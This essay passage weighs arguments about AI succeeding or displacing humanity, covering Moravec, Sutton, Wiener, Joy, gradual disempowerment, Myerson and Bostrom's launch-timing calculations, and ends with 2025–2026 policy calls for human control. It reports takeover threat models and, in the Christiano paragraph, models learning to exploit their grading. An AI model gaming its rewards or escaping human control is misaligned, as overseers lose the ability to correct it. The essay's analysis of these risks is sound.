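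Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described displacement in more detail than most critics do. Joy quotes his book *Robot*, which compares people to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the continent to North America, slightly more efficient mammals came south and wiped out nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could tax the robots and keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while", but he expected the robots, which he called "mind children", to replace humanity in the end, and he was content with that outcome.

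Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reached a similar position. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that AI, or people enhanced by AI, would inevitably succeed humanity. He argued that nobody speaks for the whole world and could call a halt, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He thought people could choose whether to see such machines as their offspring or as strangers. Even if all of this is true, it is not in itself a reason to hurry, since people can have good reason to delay something inevitable.

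Moravec and Sutton have considered displacement and accept it because something intelligent will carry on. The dispute with them is about whether that makes up for the loss of people. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects that calling AI "superhuman" assumes an answer in advance. At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver".

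Her point matters a great deal to the argument for succession. Replacing a person with a better performer is always a gain if performance at intellectual work is the only measure. But if friendship and experience also count, Moravec and Sutton need to show that the machines would have them, and nobody knows how to test a machine for experience. Her point has little bearing on whether machines could take control, since a program doesn't need feelings to run a power grid, and she agrees that such systems are dangerous.

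### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, thought people could lose control to machines less intelligent than themselves. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) mentions a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He could in principle work out why it made each move, but if that takes longer than the game, the understanding comes too late.

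He compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, who is strong enough to stand but falls over because his muscles send back no information about where his limbs are. The operator may likewise have a working off switch but not know when to press it.

Speed does harm when the machine has the wrong purpose. Wiener imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games might win on points while losing the country. Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere once a machine has started, they need to have given it the goal they actually want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Researchers have since tried to make a wrong purpose less harmful by designing machines that stop at a good enough result.

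He also thought that people want an intelligent servant to be clever enough to help and obedient enough to control, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman masters. The analogy proves little, because a slave has a life of his own to care about and a machine may not. The argument about speed is stronger because it requires only a fast machine, an imperfect goal and a mistake that people can't undo.

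### Joy's alarm and the brakes on technology

Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became worried after meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and reading part of his next book. He was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without ever deciding to hand over power and without the machines needing to seize it. Eventually the decisions would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people did keep control, he expected a tiny elite to hold it and have no further use for everybody else.

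Joy's own main fear was self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot or an engineered microbe that copies itself can spread out of control after a single mistake. Making one might take only knowledge, without rare materials or a large factory. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy had considered technology in isolation from society. They gave several examples. In 1940 a physicist promised homes and cars powered by uranium within his lifetime. In 1974 experts forecast 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but the country built roughly 100. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but protesters, regulators and shoppers stopped much of it within a few years. Self-replicating things also depend on their surroundings,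 which people can change, as they did when they used sanitation to control diseases.

Brown and Duguid were right to cite the history of modified crops, which is good evidence against anyone who calls a technology inevitable, Vinge included. But they also relied on the weakness of machines at the time. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the learning and language of a five-year-old, and cited a conference in 2000 at which experts, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace people, collectively chose zero. AI can now converse fluently and prove theorems too hard for most mathematicians, so this part of their reply is obsolete.

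The other half of Brown and Duguid's argument also has a weakness, because they assumed that powerful organisations would keep needing people. Shoppers could stop genetically modified food because the companies needed their money, and protesters could move governments that needed their votes and taxes.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures may stop serving people if AI replaces the human work they depend on. They serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. The second influence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

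Wages make up around 60 per cent of American output and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A coffee company pays workers because it needs them, and workers can spend their wages on decent coffee, which gives companies a reason to make it. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere, and companies will produce for whoever has it. Governments have a similar reason to look after the people who pay their taxes and staff their offices. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies could ignore a general strike.

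All of this could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner. A firm that kept people in charge would lose to a firm that didn't, and the winners could spend their profits lobbying against laws that might have protected everyone else. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less influence on what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs, which is the outcome Moravec predicted, reached by small steps. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, had tried to reassure him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, getting used to them is the danger, because people could fail to notice what they were losing.

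Oil states offer a partial test of the theory, because their governments can fund themselves with revenue that takes few workers to produce. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government, as the theory predicts. Norway, however, was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers, at least while the state still needs people as teachers, soldiers and police, as every state so far has.

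*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like the one in Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people are losing their influence. This assumption needs a defence, because people who see that they are losing influence may interrupt the progress while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that economic pressure would weaken politics and culture at the same time. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

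The economist Roger Myerson is more worried about the people who would remain in charge. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) divides workers into networkers, who could do their jobs from home during the pandemic, and caretakers, who had to work in person. Motors replaced physical labour, while the telegraph and telephone created more mental work, so twentieth-century organisations needed a large, literate class of networkers to run them. Myerson thinks this may have helped democracy to spread. AI can replace networkers, which would let fewer people direct larger organisations.

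Simon's theory helps explain why that would concentrate power. A ruler or chief executive with a limited mind has to delegate, which gives some power to subordinates, who can object to an order, delay it or leak it. A leader whose machines can read every report and draft every decision needs those subordinates less. So people could lose control of events to a small group of other people even if the machines work exactly as intended.

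Myerson doubts that the winners would compensate the losers and suggests taxing AI to pay for education. He thinks the countries that adopt AI first need to be the most cautious, because nobody can foresee the effects.

### What a five-year wait is worth

Advocates reply that caution also harms people. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence that did what people wanted might save most of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

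To see what is at stake in waiting to launch superhuman AI, suppose that each ordinary year of human life over the next 50 years is worth 1. Superhuman AI would double the value of every year after its launch, but launching it today would carry a 20 per cent risk of losing everything at once.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 50 × 1 | 50 |
| Launch now | 0.8 × 50 × 2 | 80 |
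| Wait five years, risk still 20% | 5 + 0.8 × 45 × 2 | 77 |
| Wait five years, risk down to 10% | 5 + 0.9 × 45 × 2 | 86 |

A wait that achieves nothing loses 3 units. Waiting is worthwhile only if it brings the risk p below 16.7 per cent, so that 5 + 90 × (1 − p) is more than 80.

An advocate who counts only the new benefits, at 1 unit a year, values a launch today at 0.8 × 50 = 40 and a launch in five years at (1 − p) × 45. She will wait only if the risk, p, falls below 11.1 per cent. She mistakenly treats a disaster as the loss of AI's benefits alone, when it would also take away the ordinary lives that people would have led without AI. If five years of research could cut the risk to 14 per cent, she would wrongly launch at once. Neglecting displacement from existence in this way always biases the calculation towards launching early.

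The calculation leaves out a good deal, including who is counted. Over 1,000 years instead of 50, waiting is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only from 20 per cent to 19.8. But someone with only ten years to live can expect 0.8 × 10 × 2 = 16 from an immediate launch, and only 15 from a launch in five years, even if waiting removes the risk completely. Old and young people may therefore prefer different launch dates even if they agree on the facts.

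The calculation also assumes that everyone who survives enjoys the doubled welfare, the condition advocates are accused of leaving out. Suppose survivors have only an even chance of keeping control or a share, and a year of life without either is worth 0.5. An average year after the launch is then worth 1.25, and launching now is worth 0.8 × 50 × 1.25 = 50, no better than never launching. The calculation can't show whether five more years would make AI any safer.

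### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom's simplest model compares outcomes by years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If p is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any p below about 97 per cent.

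That figure depends heavily on how many years of life AI would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also considers impatient people, who value each year 3 per cent less than the one before. To them, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 are worth about 18, which lowers the limit to 44 per cent.

In most of his more detailed models of when to launch, a short delay at the right moment is best. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn most about safety when they can test the system itself.

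However, the models exaggerate the harm of a short delay. They use a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which in a world of 8 billion people would mean about 550,000 deaths a day, over three times the number Bostrom himself gives. At that rate, a one-year wait has to cut a 20 per cent risk to about 18 per cent to be worthwhile. At the actual death rate, a cut to 19.4 per cent is enough. The error shrinks for longer delays and reverses for delays of many decades, because most people now alive would be old by then.

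Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret or military laboratories. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so progress could be sudden when it resumed. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban. These are real possibilities that anyone who wants a pause should address, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them and says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

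In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now, which is the paper's largest omission. His 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Changing whose lives count thus led him to nearly opposite advice. In the LessWrong discussion of the later paper, a commenter who is evidently Bostrom writes that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

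This doesn't satisfy Häggström, who thinks researchers are responsible for which calculation they publish first. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient agrees to the risks of surgery, but a company that launched a superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone without their agreement. Häggström accepts that unanimous consent is impossible and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

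Bostrom could answer that nobody consented to ageing either, and that the dying have a claim on a cure. But a surgeon still needs the patient's consent to operate. The charge of neglect fits Bostrom poorly on death, since he puts the risk of extinction at the centre of his model. It fits better on control, because his calculation doesn't distinguish a long life in which people control events from one in which they are well cared for but have no control.

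### Positions taken in 2025 and 2026

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 also asks for a form of consent, because it says the prohibition should not be lifted without strong public support. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, published at about the same time, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proved safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. Americans are a small part of Häggström's world majority, but the result gives advocates no reason to assume they would win the vote.

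Some of the most urgent warnings now come from people who helped build the technology. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report on the event, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit the grading. This is Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose, now in far more capable machines than his draughts program. Christiano's warning is an expert's judgement, and other experts give much lower odds.

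On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, warns that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

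Burnham's proposal makes governments responsible for securing human control, whereas Good had hoped that the machine would explain how to keep it under control. Oversight can still fail in the way Wiener described, if officials have the authority to stop a machine but learn too late that they should. Independent checks and prompt incident reports would help officials learn in time. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in December, so his call is not yet supported by a dedicated law.
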